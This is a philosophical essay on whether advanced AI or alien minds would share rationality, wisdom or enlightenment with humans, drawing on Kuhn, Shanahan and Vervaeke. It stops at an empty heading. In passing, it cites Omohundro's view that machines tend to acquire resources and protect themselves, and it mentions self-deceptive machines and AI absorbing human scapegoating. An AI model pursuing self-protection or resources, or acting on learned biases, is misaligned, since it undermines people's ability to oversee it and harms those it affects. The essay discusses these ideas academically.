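# Whether universals of rationality and wisdom would make advanced minds commensurable with human minds

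## What it would mean for two minds to be commensurable

Two minds are commensurable when they share a measure by which each can understand, assess or answer the other's thoughts and reasons. Human beings are mostly commensurable with one another, though they sometimes have little of this measure in common. It is an open question whether we would be commensurable with a mind far superior to ours, such as an advanced artificial intelligence or an extraterrestrial. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hope that any such mind would share enough rationality, wisdom or enlightenment with us for us to reason together.

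The claim is only that superior minds would not be completely incommensurable with ours. Complete incommensurability means having no common measure of any kind, so a single common measure is enough to rule it out. If a superior mind accepted our arithmetic, and each of us could tell that the other did, the claim would be true of that mind even if we understood nothing else about it. The claim doesn't imply that such a mind would share our values. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can follow each other's reasoning very well, and this understanding helps make each dangerous to the other.

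The claim would be trivial, though, if any shared property counted. Any two physical minds have a weight and a speed that we could compare, but neither lets anyone understand or answer a thought. The claim requires little of each mind, but it covers every superior mind, so one exception would refute it. A defender might argue that each superior mind would share something with us, though a different thing in each case. The claim that there are universals of rationality is more ambitious, since it requires one thing that all of them share with us. That is harder to establish but more useful, because we would know beforehand where to look.

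### From the square to scientific theories

The word "commensurable" comes from geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces it to Euclid's *Elements* and gives the standard example, the side and the diagonal of a square. Suppose some length fits exactly *q* times into the side and *p* times into the diagonal, and take the largest such length, so that *p* and *q* have no common factor. By Pythagoras, *p*² = 2*q*². Then *p* is even, say 2*r*, which gives *q*² = 2*r*², so *q* is even too. This contradicts *p* and *q* having no common factor, so the two lines have no common measure. We can still see that the diagonal is longer, and we can calculate that it is between 1.41 and 1.42 times the side, or find the ratio to as many decimal places as we like.

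Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalled that he and the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend had borrowed the term in 1962 to describe the relation between successive scientific theories. Both had noticed that words such as "force" and "mass" change meaning from one theory to another, and concluded that nobody could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

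In Ptolemy's astronomy, for instance, the sun is a planet and the earth isn't. The sentence "planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in that vocabulary, and Copernicus had to replace the old concept of a planet to say it. But astronomers of both schools predicted where the planets would appear in the sky, and anyone could check whose predictions were more accurate. Kuhn came to insist that the incommensurability he meant was always "local" in this way, limited to a few connected concepts. Feyerabend went further and held that no prediction from one incommensurable theory can follow from, or contradict, a prediction from the other, because the words differ in meaning throughout. Even so, he thought that experiments could favour one of them. Physicists had long known of Brownian motion, the random jitter of small particles in a fluid, but it became evidence against the older thermodynamics only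 after Einstein predicted its statistical character from the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules.

Kuhn and Feyerabend both thought that incommensurable theories could be compared to some extent, although many readers took them to deny this. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, defines the relation as one of "incomparability, or limited comparability", and limited comparability fits their view better.

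Kuhn also described how people come to understand a framework incommensurable with their own. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he kept finding passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense. They made sense once he read "motion" to include growth and decay as well as change of place. He at first called this a special kind of translation, but later said that he had instead learned a second language, which he had to keep separate from his first. His success gives some reason to hope that humans could understand stranger minds. But Kuhn and Aristotle were both human, with the same senses and much the same capacity to learn, and nobody knows how much of Kuhn's success depended on that.

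### Four senses of commensurability

Historians of science distinguish taxonomic incommensurability, which is a failure of vocabulary, from methodological incommensurability, which is the lack of fixed rules for judging between theories. For minds in general, it helps to distinguish four senses of commensurability.

- Translation: can we state its thoughts in our terms? After Kuhn this has an easier and a harder version, since we might fail to put a thought into our present vocabulary and still learn a new one. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, starts from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk we would not understand him. Wittgenstein's point was that understanding depends on a shared form of life, including biology, values and culture, and Shanahan, an AI researcher, suggests that a superhuman AI would be harder still to make out.
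- Assessment: do the same standards of good reasoning apply to both minds? This doesn't require the two to agree. Kuhn's scientists all cared about accuracy, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness, and could still reasonably disagree about a theory because they gave those values different weights.
- Practical address: can each give the other reasons it could act on? Threats, offers and warnings all count. Enemies who agree on a truce manage this without sharing values, but each must have some idea of what the other wants.
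- Experience: can we grasp what its inner life is like, if it has one? The philosopher Helen Yetter Chappell, in *Low Res Consciousness*, thinks we can't grasp the quality of an alien experience, since that would require having it ourselves. She is more hopeful about its structure. We can make some sense, for example, of an experience as of an object that has colour but no particular colour.

An invented case shows how a mind could be commensurable with ours in one sense but not in another. Suppose that a mind in another solar system sends us mathematical proofs in a formal notation so simple that a short computer program can check every step. Some of the proofs solve problems that our best mathematicians could not. The same mind also takes small moons apart, arranges the rubble in rings, leaves them for a decade and then scatters them. Every hypothesis we form about its goals turns out to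 be wrong when it makes the next ring.

In assessment, we have much in common with this mind, at least in deduction, because its proofs are valid by our rules. We can translate its theorems but not its plans, and we know nothing of its experience. Practical address is possible in some cases. If we pointed out a gap in a proof and it sent back a repaired version, we would have given it a reason and it would have acted on it. But we would still have no idea how to ask it to leave our own moon alone. By the definition above, this mind is not completely incommensurable with us, and the hopeful claim is true of it. Most people would want more than that from the word "commensurable", and they would be right to ask which of the four senses a given argument establishes.

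A dog and its owner are a real example of nearly the opposite case. Each can get the other to do things, and the owner has at least a rough idea of what the dog's fear or excitement is like, but the dog can't assess any step of the owner's arithmetic.

### Understanding in one direction

The dog example also shows that understanding may be one-sided. The owner understands why the vet is giving the injection, and the dog doesn't. A superior mind might likewise be able to follow every thought we have, while we could follow few of its thoughts.

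In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) claims to prove that some minds are impossible for any human to fully understand. He treats minds as computer programs and argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, while some other minds have far more, so the pigeonhole principle applies (there are more items than slots to put them in). The argument may well be sound if full understanding means holding a separate state of one's own for each state of the other mind. But that is a strange standard, because a machine that only counts up to some enormous number has more states than a human brain, and a child can understand it completely by learning the one short rule that covers them all. A mind would be beyond our understanding if it had no short description that we could use, and we can't tell by counting states whether superior minds are like that.

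Yampolskiy also proposes that one mind understands how another functions if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. Prediction is a reasonable sign of some kinds of understanding, but it is too strict a test of whether one mind can assess another's work. Nobody could have predicted the proofs in the invented case, or we would have found them ourselves, but we can follow them line by line. Checking an argument is often much easier than finding it, so a weaker mind may still be able to assess some of a stronger mind's work.

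Commensurability, as defined, requires each mind to understand, assess or answer the other. A superior mind that understood us thoroughly but remained closed to us in all four senses would therefore not be commensurable with ours.

### Necessary and convergent universals

The hopeful argument depends on universals, which are features that every mind of a given class has. A universal feature is necessary if no mind could belong to the class without it, and convergent if minds in the class tend to develop it from different starting points, even though they could in principle lack it.

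The essayist Paul Graham offers a good candidate for a necessary universal in *Alien Truth* (2022). He asks which truths we would share with any intelligent beings, beyond those of mathematics and physics. His suggestions include Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and the principle that a controlled experiment justifies more confidence in the hypothesis it tests. He says we might find that nobody can build something we'd call intelligent that doesn't use Occam's razor, and that we might even prove this one day. Shanahan proposes another universal, that any being that investigates the world rationally must distinguish how things seem from how they are. The usual example of convergence comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued, in Yampolskiy's summary, that intelligent machines with all sorts of goals will want to acquire resources and protect themselves.

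Necessary and convergent universals call for different evidence. To show that a universal is necessary, one needs an argument about what a mind is, and a single clear counterexample defeats it. Such an argument could also succeed merely by defining "mind" to include the feature. Refusing to call something a mind because it lacks the feature doesn't make it any less powerful or baffling. (Donald Davidson's argument that we can't interpret a speaker at all without taking most of its beliefs to be true is open to this worry.) To show that a universal is convergent, one needs a mechanism or a good spread of independent cases, and the claim can survive exceptions. A convergent universal therefore supports only the conclusion that most superior minds would be commensurable with us, and it doesn't cover minds that haven't yet converged.

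### The space of possible minds

Either kind of universal must hold across some class of minds. Writers usually picture the widest class as a space, following the British philosopher Aaron Sloman's "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984). According to Yampolskiy, Sloman thought it a mistake to divide the universe into things with minds and things without, or to place minds along one smooth scale. He held that the space has many discontinuities, and he wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by the kinds of machinery that could produce them. Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* later repeated the advice to study many kinds of mind, natural and artificial, along with the requirements that each kind meets. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) says the space contains the biological minds of this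 planet, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence that anyone might build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws the space of possible minds as a huge map on which all human beings fit into one tiny circle. The map can mislead, because the circle's small size shows only that there are a great many other minds, not how strange they are. Yampolskiy, for example, proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one mind with a favourite number and repeatedly copying it with the next number up. Every mind on that list would get on perfectly well with the original.

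Four classes matter for the argument.

The class of all possible minds is the widest and the hardest to say anything about, partly because there is no agreed definition of a mind. It may include minds without limits. One candidate is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with infinite computing power, though Yudkowsky, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, questions whether we would recognise it as a mind at all.

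The phrase "all finite minds" excludes such cases. A finite mind has limited time, memory, energy and information. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with infinite computing power could solve any problem by trying every possibility, but a finite mind has to use shortcuts that give good enough answers. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses the term "relevance realization" for the way a mind picks out what matters from far more information than it could search. Any mind we meet or build will presumably be finite, so little is lost by limiting the hope to finite minds.

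The class of all evolved minds is narrower again. It includes animals and probably extraterrestrials, whose ancestors had to survive and reproduce, but excludes most of the artificial minds that prompt the question today. The class of all minds trained on human records includes present language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Because of that training, a resemblance to human thought is least surprising in this class, and is therefore the weakest evidence about any other class.

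If a feature is necessary to every finite mind, then every evolved mind has it. But even if most finite minds converge on a habit of reasoning, a whole family of artificial minds might never do so.

### The terms of the hopeful argument

The features that are supposed to be universal need working definitions.

- Intelligence is the capacity to solve many kinds of problem in many kinds of setting. Shanahan gives nearly this definition and credits it to the AI researcher Shane Legg.
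- Epistemic rationality is forming and correcting beliefs in proportion to the evidence.
- Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. The definition leaves the ends open, as does the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
- Wisdom is good judgement in problems that have no set method, including knowing one's own limits. Philosophers dispute whether it also requires good ends. If it does, then anyone who says that all superior minds would be wise has already said that they would have good ends, and needs a separate argument for it.
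- Enlightenment is a lasting freedom from deep self-deception, especially about the self, as contemplative traditions such as Buddhism describe it. The eighteenth-century movement of the same name is a different matter.

A shared feature is not yet a common measure. Two people might reason equally well in languages that neither could ever learn, and get nowhere with each other. So the argument needs a premise about recognition as well as one about sharing, and in its simplest form it runs:

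1. Every finite mind superior to ours would have certain forms of rationality, and perhaps of wisdom and enlightenment, either necessarily or by convergence.
2. Human minds have those forms too, at least in part, and each side could recognise them in the other.
3. So no finite mind superior to ours would be completely incommensurable with us.

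## The hope that finite minds share rationality, wisdom and enlightenment

John Vervaeke of the University of Toronto gives the fullest version of this hope in *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (Vervaeke 2023), a video essay responding to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. He and the editor Shawn Coyne then began turning the essay into *Mentoring the Machines*, a planned series of four books for general readers. In early 2024 he presented the argument again on Ken Lowry's discussion channel, Climbing Mount Sophia, where two Christian thinkers, the icon carver Jonathan Pageau and the philosopher D. C. Schindler, raised objections.

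Vervaeke describes a series of choices that engineers will face, which he calls thresholds, and says what he thinks could follow from each. He doesn't present this as a proof that superior minds must be commensurable with ours. The numbered argument below is a reconstruction from his summary and his interviews. Steps 1 to 6 stay close to what he says. Step 7 states his hope more strongly than he did in the discussion where he said he wanted machines that would be "humbled before the true, the good, and the beautiful like us" and would therefore form a community with us.

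1. A finite mind in a complex world faces far more information, and far more courses of action, than it could ever search.
2. So it must ignore most of them and treat a few as obviously relevant.
3. The process that makes it intelligent in this way also makes it prone to self-deception, because it will sometimes ignore the very thing it needed to notice.
4. Rationality is the correction of this self-deception, and wisdom is skilled correction in situations that are complex, new and ill-defined.
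5. A mind corrects itself only if it cares about the truth, and for that it needs a self-maintaining body and other agents who recognise it as one of them.
6. However mighty such a mind becomes, it meets a reality much larger than itself, and may learn humility.
7. Human beings are in the same position, so any such mind would share forms of rationality and wisdom with us that each side could recognise.

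This argument is attractive because it starts from the predicament of a finite mind and assumes nothing about where the mind came from. If it works, it applies to extraterrestrials and machines as well as animals.

### Too many options to search

On Into the Impossible, the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, Vervaeke explained why a mind needs what he calls relevance realization. There is too much information around you to take in, too many combinations of memories to go through, and too many things you could do next. You don't have time to check each item for relevance. Instead, a few things strike you as obvious and you never consider the rest. Physics doesn't make one thing more obvious than another, so the mind has to produce the obviousness itself, and he thinks nobody yet understands how.

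Suppose a game offers 30 moves at every turn and lasts 60 turns. There are 30^60 ways to play it, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that checked a billion billion paths a second could go through every way of playing the first 17 turns within a year. A computer a trillion times faster would get to turn 25. A superior mind could see further ahead than we can, but extra speed would help it very little, and it would still have to leave nearly all of the game unexamined.

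A mind that ignores most options won't necessarily make mistakes. Take a map with 60 rows of towns, 30 towns to a row, and a road from each town to every town in the next row. There are again 30^60 routes from the first row to the last. You can find the shortest by going row by row, using the shortest routes to the towns in one row to work out the shortest routes to the towns in the next. That takes 59 × 30 × 30 = 53,100 small sums. A laptop does this instantly, and the answer is certainly right, even though the program never looks at most of the routes individually. The method works because the best way onward from a town doesn't depend on how you got there.

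Some problems have a structure like this and a superior mind would presumably find it in many places where we haven't. But it seems very unlikely that everything a mind has to deal with is so convenient, especially when it has to deal with other minds. Vervaeke's first two steps look safe if we take them to be about open-ended problems in a world that the mind hasn't fully mapped. (A research programme called resource-rational analysis tries to work out what the best use of limited computation would be.)

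A more serious difficulty for getting commensurability from these steps is that finitude gives every mind some filter but doesn't make the filters alike. A bee and a bat in the same garden both ignore almost everything in it, but they ignore different things. Vervaeke himself insists that relevance is always relevance to someone with particular needs. If so, a mind with very different needs would find different things obvious, and we might be no better at following its plans than at predicting the rings of rubble in the earlier example of the moon-dismantling mind. The two minds could still both know that their own filters can mislead them. That would give them a real but limited common measure, since each could understand a warning that it may be overlooking something.

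### Self-deception and intelligence

In the podcast interview *The Outer Limits of Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke used driving as an example of self-deception. People get into their cars more calmly than the risk warrants. Mental shortcuts cause this calm, but people couldn't replace them by calculating all the probabilities, because they would again face too many options to consider.

This is a broad use of "self-deception", since the driver hasn't hidden anything from himself and many people would just call him mistaken. In this sense, any finite mind in an open-ended world will sometimes deceive itself, because it will sometimes ignore the wrong thing. Contemplative traditions usually mean something deeper, a false picture of oneself that persists even after one is told about it. Vervaeke does offer a reason why some errors persist, which is that the processes that determine what seems relevant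 to a person are adaptive. When the person interferes with one part, the rest can reorganise and restore the old pattern, which is why knowing that he should stop does a smoker so little good. But this is a claim about how human minds are built. A mind that could inspect and rewrite its own filters might be much easier to correct, or it might be harder to correct if those filters determined what it saw when it inspected them.

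On Into the Impossible, he said that cultures have dealt with the problem by developing "ecologies of practices", groups of exercises that correct and restrain one another, and have mostly kept them within religions. He thinks the people we call wise are those who can see through illusion and find what is most relevant in a messy situation. This fits the earlier definition of wisdom fairly well, but does not yet cover good ends.

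Vervaeke thinks rationality is more than intelligence. He told Pageau on Climbing Mount Sophia that intelligence accounts for only "maybe 30%" of the variance in rationality and even less of the variance in wisdom. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West did much of the research behind claims like this. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they reported seven studies in which many well-known biases had little or no correlation with cognitive ability. More able people were about as likely as others to favour arguments for their own side, to shift their estimates towards an irrelevant number, and to keep spending on something because they had already spent money on it. In a further experiment, ability did help people avoid some errors, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion was believable.

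So the answer depends on which errors one counts. "Weakly" also understates Vervaeke's own figure, because 30% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, which psychologists normally consider large. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many reasoning tasks into one long test, described in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Total scores on it correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, or roughly half the variance. All these figures come from comparisons among humans, so we can't infer from them whether rationality would keep pace with intelligence in a mind far outside the human range.

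A weak link between intelligence and rationality is an odd basis for a hopeful argument. If intelligence doesn't bring rationality with it, a mind could be far more intelligent than ours and still be badly irrational, and step 7 wouldn't apply to it. Vervaeke accepts this. In Voices with Vervaeke's *Can AI Ever Be Truly Conscious?*, he recalled predicting that engineers who worked on intelligence alone would produce "highly intelligent but highly self-deceptive machines", and said that we now have them. His argument therefore covers only superior minds that have become rational, while the claim that no superior mind would be completely incommensurable with ours covers all of them. A machine that deceived itself about itself, as brilliant people often do, could still outclass us in physics and in war, which counts against the reply that a self-deceived mind isn't really superior.

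Vervaeke offers a reason to expect convergence. As machines become more powerful, their self-deceptions will do more damage, investors will start losing millions, and companies will have a strong motive to build in real self-correction. Pageau's first objection is that greed and competition are driving AI development, like an agency that nobody controls, which he called Mammon. He pointed out that Elon Musk called OpenAI's work extremely dangerous and then started building a rival model. Vervaeke agreed that these forces were at work, but replied that people inside the companies were listening to him and that he claimed only "rational hope", well short of a 70% chance.

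Pageau seems to have the stronger economic argument in this exchange. Markets punish errors that cost the owner money. Pageau's example was social media, where companies that wanted people's attention ended up feeding them rage and profited from it. A company under that pressure would correct its machine's expensive mistakes and leave the profitable ones alone, so we'd expect its machines to be competent more than wise.

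### Caring about the truth

Vervaeke next claims that a mind won't correct itself unless it cares about the truth, and that only a living thing can care. On Into the Impossible he compared a fire with a paramecium, a single-celled organism. Both organise themselves, but the paramecium also moves towards food and away from poison, and so maintains the conditions it needs to exist. He calls such a system "autopoietic", or self-making. It has real needs, so some facts matter to it. In humans, the capacity that began as caring about food came to be used for caring about what is true, good and beautiful, much as the tongue came to be used for speech, though it didn't originally evolve for that.

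Vervaeke draws on the physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert. On Voices with Vervaeke, he reported their view that information means something to a system when it helps cause the system to continue existing. He argued that present language models have nothing at stake in this way. They carry out one part of relevance realization, a repeated compressing and particularising of information, but depend on people for the rest. People wrote the text, arranged the internet around what holds their attention, and judged which of the models' answers were strange. He calls the result a pantomime. In early 2024 he denied that the models had general intelligence, because a model's score on one kind of test didn't predict its score on another. But in *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke (2025) grants them forms of generalised intelligence, while still denying that they have bodies or care about anything.

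In notes on the first half-hour of the essay, the blog New Savanna (2023) complains of too much talk of autopoiesis and emergence, which it considers "stand-ins for things we don't understand".

This part of the argument has two gaps. The comparison with the tongue shows only that a living thing can come to care about truth, not that living things generally will. Most organisms maintain themselves without caring about truth, and for some a flattering falsehood might be better for survival. Self-maintenance also gives a mind interests of its own, which could conflict with ours. Vervaeke acknowledges this when he warns that robotic bodies would make it far harder to keep machines from harming us.

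The other gap is between correcting errors and caring about them. A ship's navigation system compares its estimated position with a satellite fix and adjusts the estimate. It has no needs and, as far as anyone can tell, cares about nothing. Vervaeke would say that it makes the correction for us, not for itself, and that real understanding requires correcting errors for oneself. He may be right about understanding, but whether we could assess another mind's reasoning depends on whether that mind responds to evidence. We could check the work of a mind that reliably corrected itself even if it cared about nothing. So if Vervaeke is wrong about the need for caring, one kind of commensurability becomes easier to achieve.

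Schindler wanted to go further than Vervaeke in the other direction. On Climbing Mount Sophia, he argued that intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting, and that engineers copy only the acting. In his view, a living thing has a unity that comes before its parts, which it passes on to its offspring. People make things by assembling parts, and he doubted that this could ever produce the same kind of unity. He joked that he would take an AI seriously when he saw it excrete, since that would be a sign of an organic relation to its surroundings.

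Vervaeke agreed that there is no intelligence without life, but denied that this makes it impossible to make a living mind. He said that airplanes really fly and don't just simulate flight, since he had really gone to Dallas on one. Engineers had also learned from airplanes that lift and propulsion, both of which a bird's wings provide, can be separated. Schindler answered that building something that flies is not building a bird. Vervaeke also challenged the idea of a unity that no one could put together. He said that a human body is itself a society of billions of living things, and that some of his students are trying to make chemical systems that sustain themselves and solve problems. He suspected Schindler of a hidden vitalism, the belief that life contains some special ingredient. Schindler denied it and said that he meant Aristotle's distinction between form and matter.

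They didn't settle this, and Vervaeke said it might come down to a clash of intuitions. If Schindler is right, no machine will be a mind, so the claim about superior minds will apply only to extraterrestrials and perhaps angels. It won't tell us whether we could reason with a very capable machine.

The philosopher Johannes Niederhauser asked on Voices with Vervaeke whether anyone could specify wisdom by a set of parameters, and why we shouldn't leave the machines as tools. Vervaeke answered that engineers don't specify the parameters of intelligence either. The machines organise themselves and keep surprising their makers. On the second question, he would say that we could leave them as tools, since this is one of the choices he calls thresholds, but that we would then have increasingly powerful machines with no real ability to correct themselves.

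### Recognition, humility and three outcomes

Vervaeke argues that a mind couldn't become rational on its own. He follows the German philosopher Hegel, for whom norms arise when agents recognise one another as agents and hold one another to account. He also gives a technical reason, the trade-off between bias and variance. A learner that fits its data too loosely misses real patterns, and one that fits too closely mistakes noise for pattern. No balance between the two is best for every problem, so it helps to have several learners that balance them differently and can criticise one another. Rational machines would therefore have to be a community with a culture.

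The argument requires the machines to recognise one another, but not to recognise us. It therefore doesn't show that their minds would be commensurable with ours, which would take something close to mutual recognition between them and us. Human scientists, for example, hold one another to account without consulting chimpanzees. The real case for expecting machines to recognise us is that, if they learned from us as children do, they would start with our norms. This case covers only minds we bring up, and not an alien civilisation, which could meet all of Hegel's conditions without having heard of us.

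Vervaeke thinks we should bring machines up, which he calls "mentoring". In the essay, as New Savanna quotes it, he told engineers not to "code into them rules and values" and to ask instead, "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?" He argues that a mind able to transcend itself will outgrow any rules people write into it. Parents face the same problem, and try to get their children to care about the right things, with no guarantee of success. So he would teach machines to care as strongly as they can about what is true, good and beautiful. On Climbing Mount Sophia, he described this as aligning them to God and not to us, which he meant "non-theistically".

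He expects such machines to discover that "no matter how mighty they are, they are insignificant" beside the complexity of reality, and hopes this would make them humble. The discovery would be sound, since no finite mind can search everything, but how they would respond to it is less certain. A mind could be very humble about the universe and still have no interest in our opinion of it. Humility would make a superior mind willing to hear that it was wrong, but it would listen to us only if it also thought we might know something.

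Pageau doubted that powerful machines could be sages. He said that the wise are almost invisible and that people who do notice them often want to kill them, whereas these machines have enormous reach and funding. Vervaeke answered that he admired Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha for their ability to adapt to whoever they were talking to, and he asked Pageau to imagine this ability magnified along with intelligence. This is perhaps his best point about commensurability, although he made it in passing. If a superior mind were wise in this way, it would make most of the effort needed for us to understand it, as a good teacher does with a child. We would understand only the part of its thinking that could be put in our terms, but that might give us plenty to reason with.

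Another of Pageau's objections supports the claim that machines would be commensurable with us. He doesn't see how humans could make anything that isn't derived from their own consciousness, so he expects AI either to increase some people's power or to be a parasite on all of us. A mind derived from ours should have a good deal in common with it, but that could include our vices. Pageau's example was scapegoating, which he thinks has run through human societies for tens of thousands of years and is built into our language without our noticing. A machine that learned from that language could pick up the habit and act on it, perhaps without its makers noticing. Vervaeke replied that the language also contains the teachings of the Buddha, Plato and Jesus, who undermined the logic of sacrifice, and that people could take care to include more of these teachings in what machines learn from.

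If machines do come to care about truth and to correct themselves, Vervaeke sees three possible outcomes.

- They work out how to become enlightened, and then help us to do the same, since "that's what enlightened beings do".
- They turn out to be incapable of it, in which case we learn what is special about us and get better at cultivating it.
- They become enlightened and leave, like the operating systems in the film *Her*. He considers this the least likely.

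Schindler or Pageau (the recording doesn't make clear which) suggested a further possibility, that they might ask us to leave.

The second outcome, a machine that is rational and self-correcting but incapable of enlightenment, matters most here because it would mean that enlightenment isn't universal among superior minds. Vervaeke treats this as an open question that the machines would help to answer. Even on his account, then, the hope that finite minds share enlightenment is weaker than the hope that they share some form of rationality. He also tends to describe enlightenment by what it does. PBS's *Finding Meaning Through Our Common Connections*, an episode of a series on wisdom in which he was the guest, presents it as a "flow state of orienting", in which what is deepest in a person meets what is deepest in the world. That description could in principle fit a machine, but it's hard to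 see how anyone would test whether it did.

Vervaeke doubts that enlightened machines would leave, because there is no record of enlightened beings doing so. He says all the historical evidence shows their compassion growing to take in other people, other sentient beings and reality itself. But those enlightened beings were all human, so they had a human capacity for sympathy to extend. The record would also favour those who stayed, since a sage who went off into the forest and taught nobody would have left no disciples to write about him. Buddhist tradition describes people rather like this, the *pratyekabuddhas* or solitary buddhas, who reach enlightenment by themselves and don't found a teaching.

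Compassion belongs to the stronger claim that superior minds would share our values, which directly conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. If the machines left, that would not refute the more modest claim that we could understand them, because we might well understand their reasons for leaving.

### Shanahan's four stages

Shanahan came to a similar hope by a different route in 2012, more than a decade before Vervaeke's essay. In "Satori Before Singularity" (*satori* is a Zen word for awakening), he considers what a mind of a better kind than ours would be like, excluding minds that are only faster, larger or more numerous than human-level ones. This superior mind would have overcome a fault in how human thought works, and he describes it as the last of four stages.

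- A non-reflective creature, such as an infant or most animals, can't tell how things seem from how they are.
- A pre-reflective creature can. It forms hypotheses and tests them, and it knows that it can be wrong.
- A reflective creature has gone on to wonder, as Descartes did, whether it might be wrong about everything. All it can be sure of is its own thinking, so it comes to see itself as a self cut off from the world, and then it can't work out how mind and body are related.
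- A post-reflective creature has struggled with these questions for a long time and no longer feels that they need an answer. It doesn't think of itself as divided from the world in any deep sense.

The Cartesian doubt also appears outside modern Western philosophy. Shanahan points to Plato's *Theaetetus* and to the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who dreamed that he was a butterfly. The last stage is hard to describe because its most obvious sign is silence about metaphysics, and young children are silent about it too. Shanahan's models for this stage are the later Wittgenstein and Buddhism. In one Zen story, a man hangs from a branch by his teeth while a passer-by asks him a profound question. He fails if he says nothing, and he falls to his death if he opens his mouth to answer. A student who has to say what he would do is supposed to eventually stop looking for the answer.

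A post-reflective mind would go about its daily affairs much as we do, but it wouldn't worry about some things that trouble us. For example, if someone offered to upload you to a computer, you would want to know whether you would survive. A post-reflective mind would think there was no such fact to know, because it would have given up the idea of a bounded self that either survives or doesn't.

Shanahan thinks that humans can hardly ever reach this stage. Evolution shaped our minds to keep one organism and its offspring alive, so we have a deeply ingrained sense of a self that must be protected, which an AI need not have. A few people may reach the stage after decades of training, but he finds little reliable evidence of them, and thinks the mental reorganisation would be so radical that we'd have to call it pathological.

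To show what a mind without the idea of a self might be like, Shanahan borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Campbell, who imagined intelligent creatures that frequently split in two like amoebas and frequently merge. Each half of a split inherits the original's whole psychology, and a merged creature gets as much as possible of both. Campbell argued that the idea of a self wouldn't apply to them. Shanahan worries that creatures interrupted so often couldn't finish a train of thought, so he gives them stable periods between splits and merges. They could then do science and could still suspect that everything was a deception. But where Descartes concluded "I think, therefore I am", they would more naturally conclude only that there is thought. Splitting and merging would be far easier for software than for living things, because a computer can copy and join pieces of memory.

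Such creatures might not reach the same state as a Zen master. The master has overcome an illusion about the self that the creatures would hardly have had to begin with, so their peace of mind would be more like that of someone who has never smoked than of someone who has quit. If enlightenment means freedom from self-deception, they might have it from birth, but they wouldn't know what it was like to need it. A human who still has the illusion might therefore find them harder to talk to than a human sage.

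Shanahan's boldest claim is that the series from pre-reflective to post-reflective may be the only path through the space of possible minds. He argues that sophisticated thought probably requires a vast number of processes running at once, and a way to bring them all to bear on a single problem. In his view, anything arranged like that has a unity of purpose, which other things can thwart, and it is natural to call it conscious and capable of suffering. Once it can reflect, it can hope to be free of suffering altogether, and if it understands the post-reflective condition, it will want to attain that condition.

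Every step in this argument is open to doubt, the later ones more so. Having a purpose that could be thwarted is a weak reason to think a system suffers, since by that reasoning a chess program would suffer whenever it lost. A creature might also understand the post-reflective condition and not want it. Many people have read a good deal of Buddhist philosophy and still want to survive as themselves.

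Shanahan concedes that the path leaves room for beings "unimaginably different to ourselves", and for any number of powerful and destructive AIs that stay at the reflective or pre-reflective stage for ever. He makes no predictions, and says we may not even have the concepts to understand all the alternatives. His claim is that any mind would have to follow the path to be better than ours in kind, not that every powerful mind must follow it to the end. He says that a post-reflective mind's motives probably wouldn't resemble those of either the benevolent or the psychopathic AI of fiction. It might have no wish to improve itself or build a successor, in which case the runaway growth of machine intelligence that some people expect would stop.

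Most of what we would have in common with such a mind, then, would be in its past. Like us, it would once have distinguished appearance from reality and worried about being deceived, and it ought to recognise our philosophical troubles even if it no longer had them. Minds that take the path would therefore not be completely incommensurable with ours, though we might still have very little idea what they wanted.

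Vervaeke and Shanahan both expect something like enlightenment in the best minds, and both assume that enlightenment is a single condition, which scholars of the contemplative traditions dispute. But they disagree about how a machine would reach it. Vervaeke thinks a machine must first have a self to maintain, or it won't care about anything. Shanahan thinks concern for the self is the obstacle, and that machines have an advantage because they could do without it. The two views don't entirely contradict each other, because Shanahan allows his creatures the everyday ability to tell themselves from other things and rejects only the metaphysical self. Still, a creature that expects to merge with its neighbour tomorrow has much less to maintain than a paramecium does. The two would therefore give opposite advice about whether to give a machine a lasting body of its own in order to make it wise.

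In his later essay *Conscious Exotica* (*Aeon*, 2016), Shanahan charted possible minds by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness. He was interested in whether a being could have a high capacity for consciousness and yet be very unlike a human. Following Wittgenstein again, he argued that nothing about a mind is hidden in principle, so if such a being were conscious, we could come to recognise that it was, though we might have to study it closely before we found any way to interact with it. This hope for commensurability doesn't depend on the other mind being wise.

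In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan returned to Buddhism and asked what time and selfhood could be like for today's language models if they were conscious. A model can carry on many conversations at once and does nothing between messages, and a user can copy a conversation and continue it in two directions, so models already do some of what Campbell's creatures do. Shanahan found that our words for consciousness barely apply to such a case, and that trying to make them fit leads to something like what Buddhists call emptiness. He meant this to loosen our own ideas about the self, and didn't claim that the models had reached any insight. The models also write "I" as readily as Descartes did, because they learned to write from human text.

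## The argument that nothing wholly unintelligible could count as a mind

Vervaeke and Shanahan hope that superior minds would have something in common with ours. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) argued that we can't make sense of a language that we couldn't translate at all. If he was right, and if a superior mind would have a language, then we can know in advance that no such mind could be completely incommensurable with ours, because anything wholly unintelligible to us wouldn't be a mind.

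### Total failure of translation

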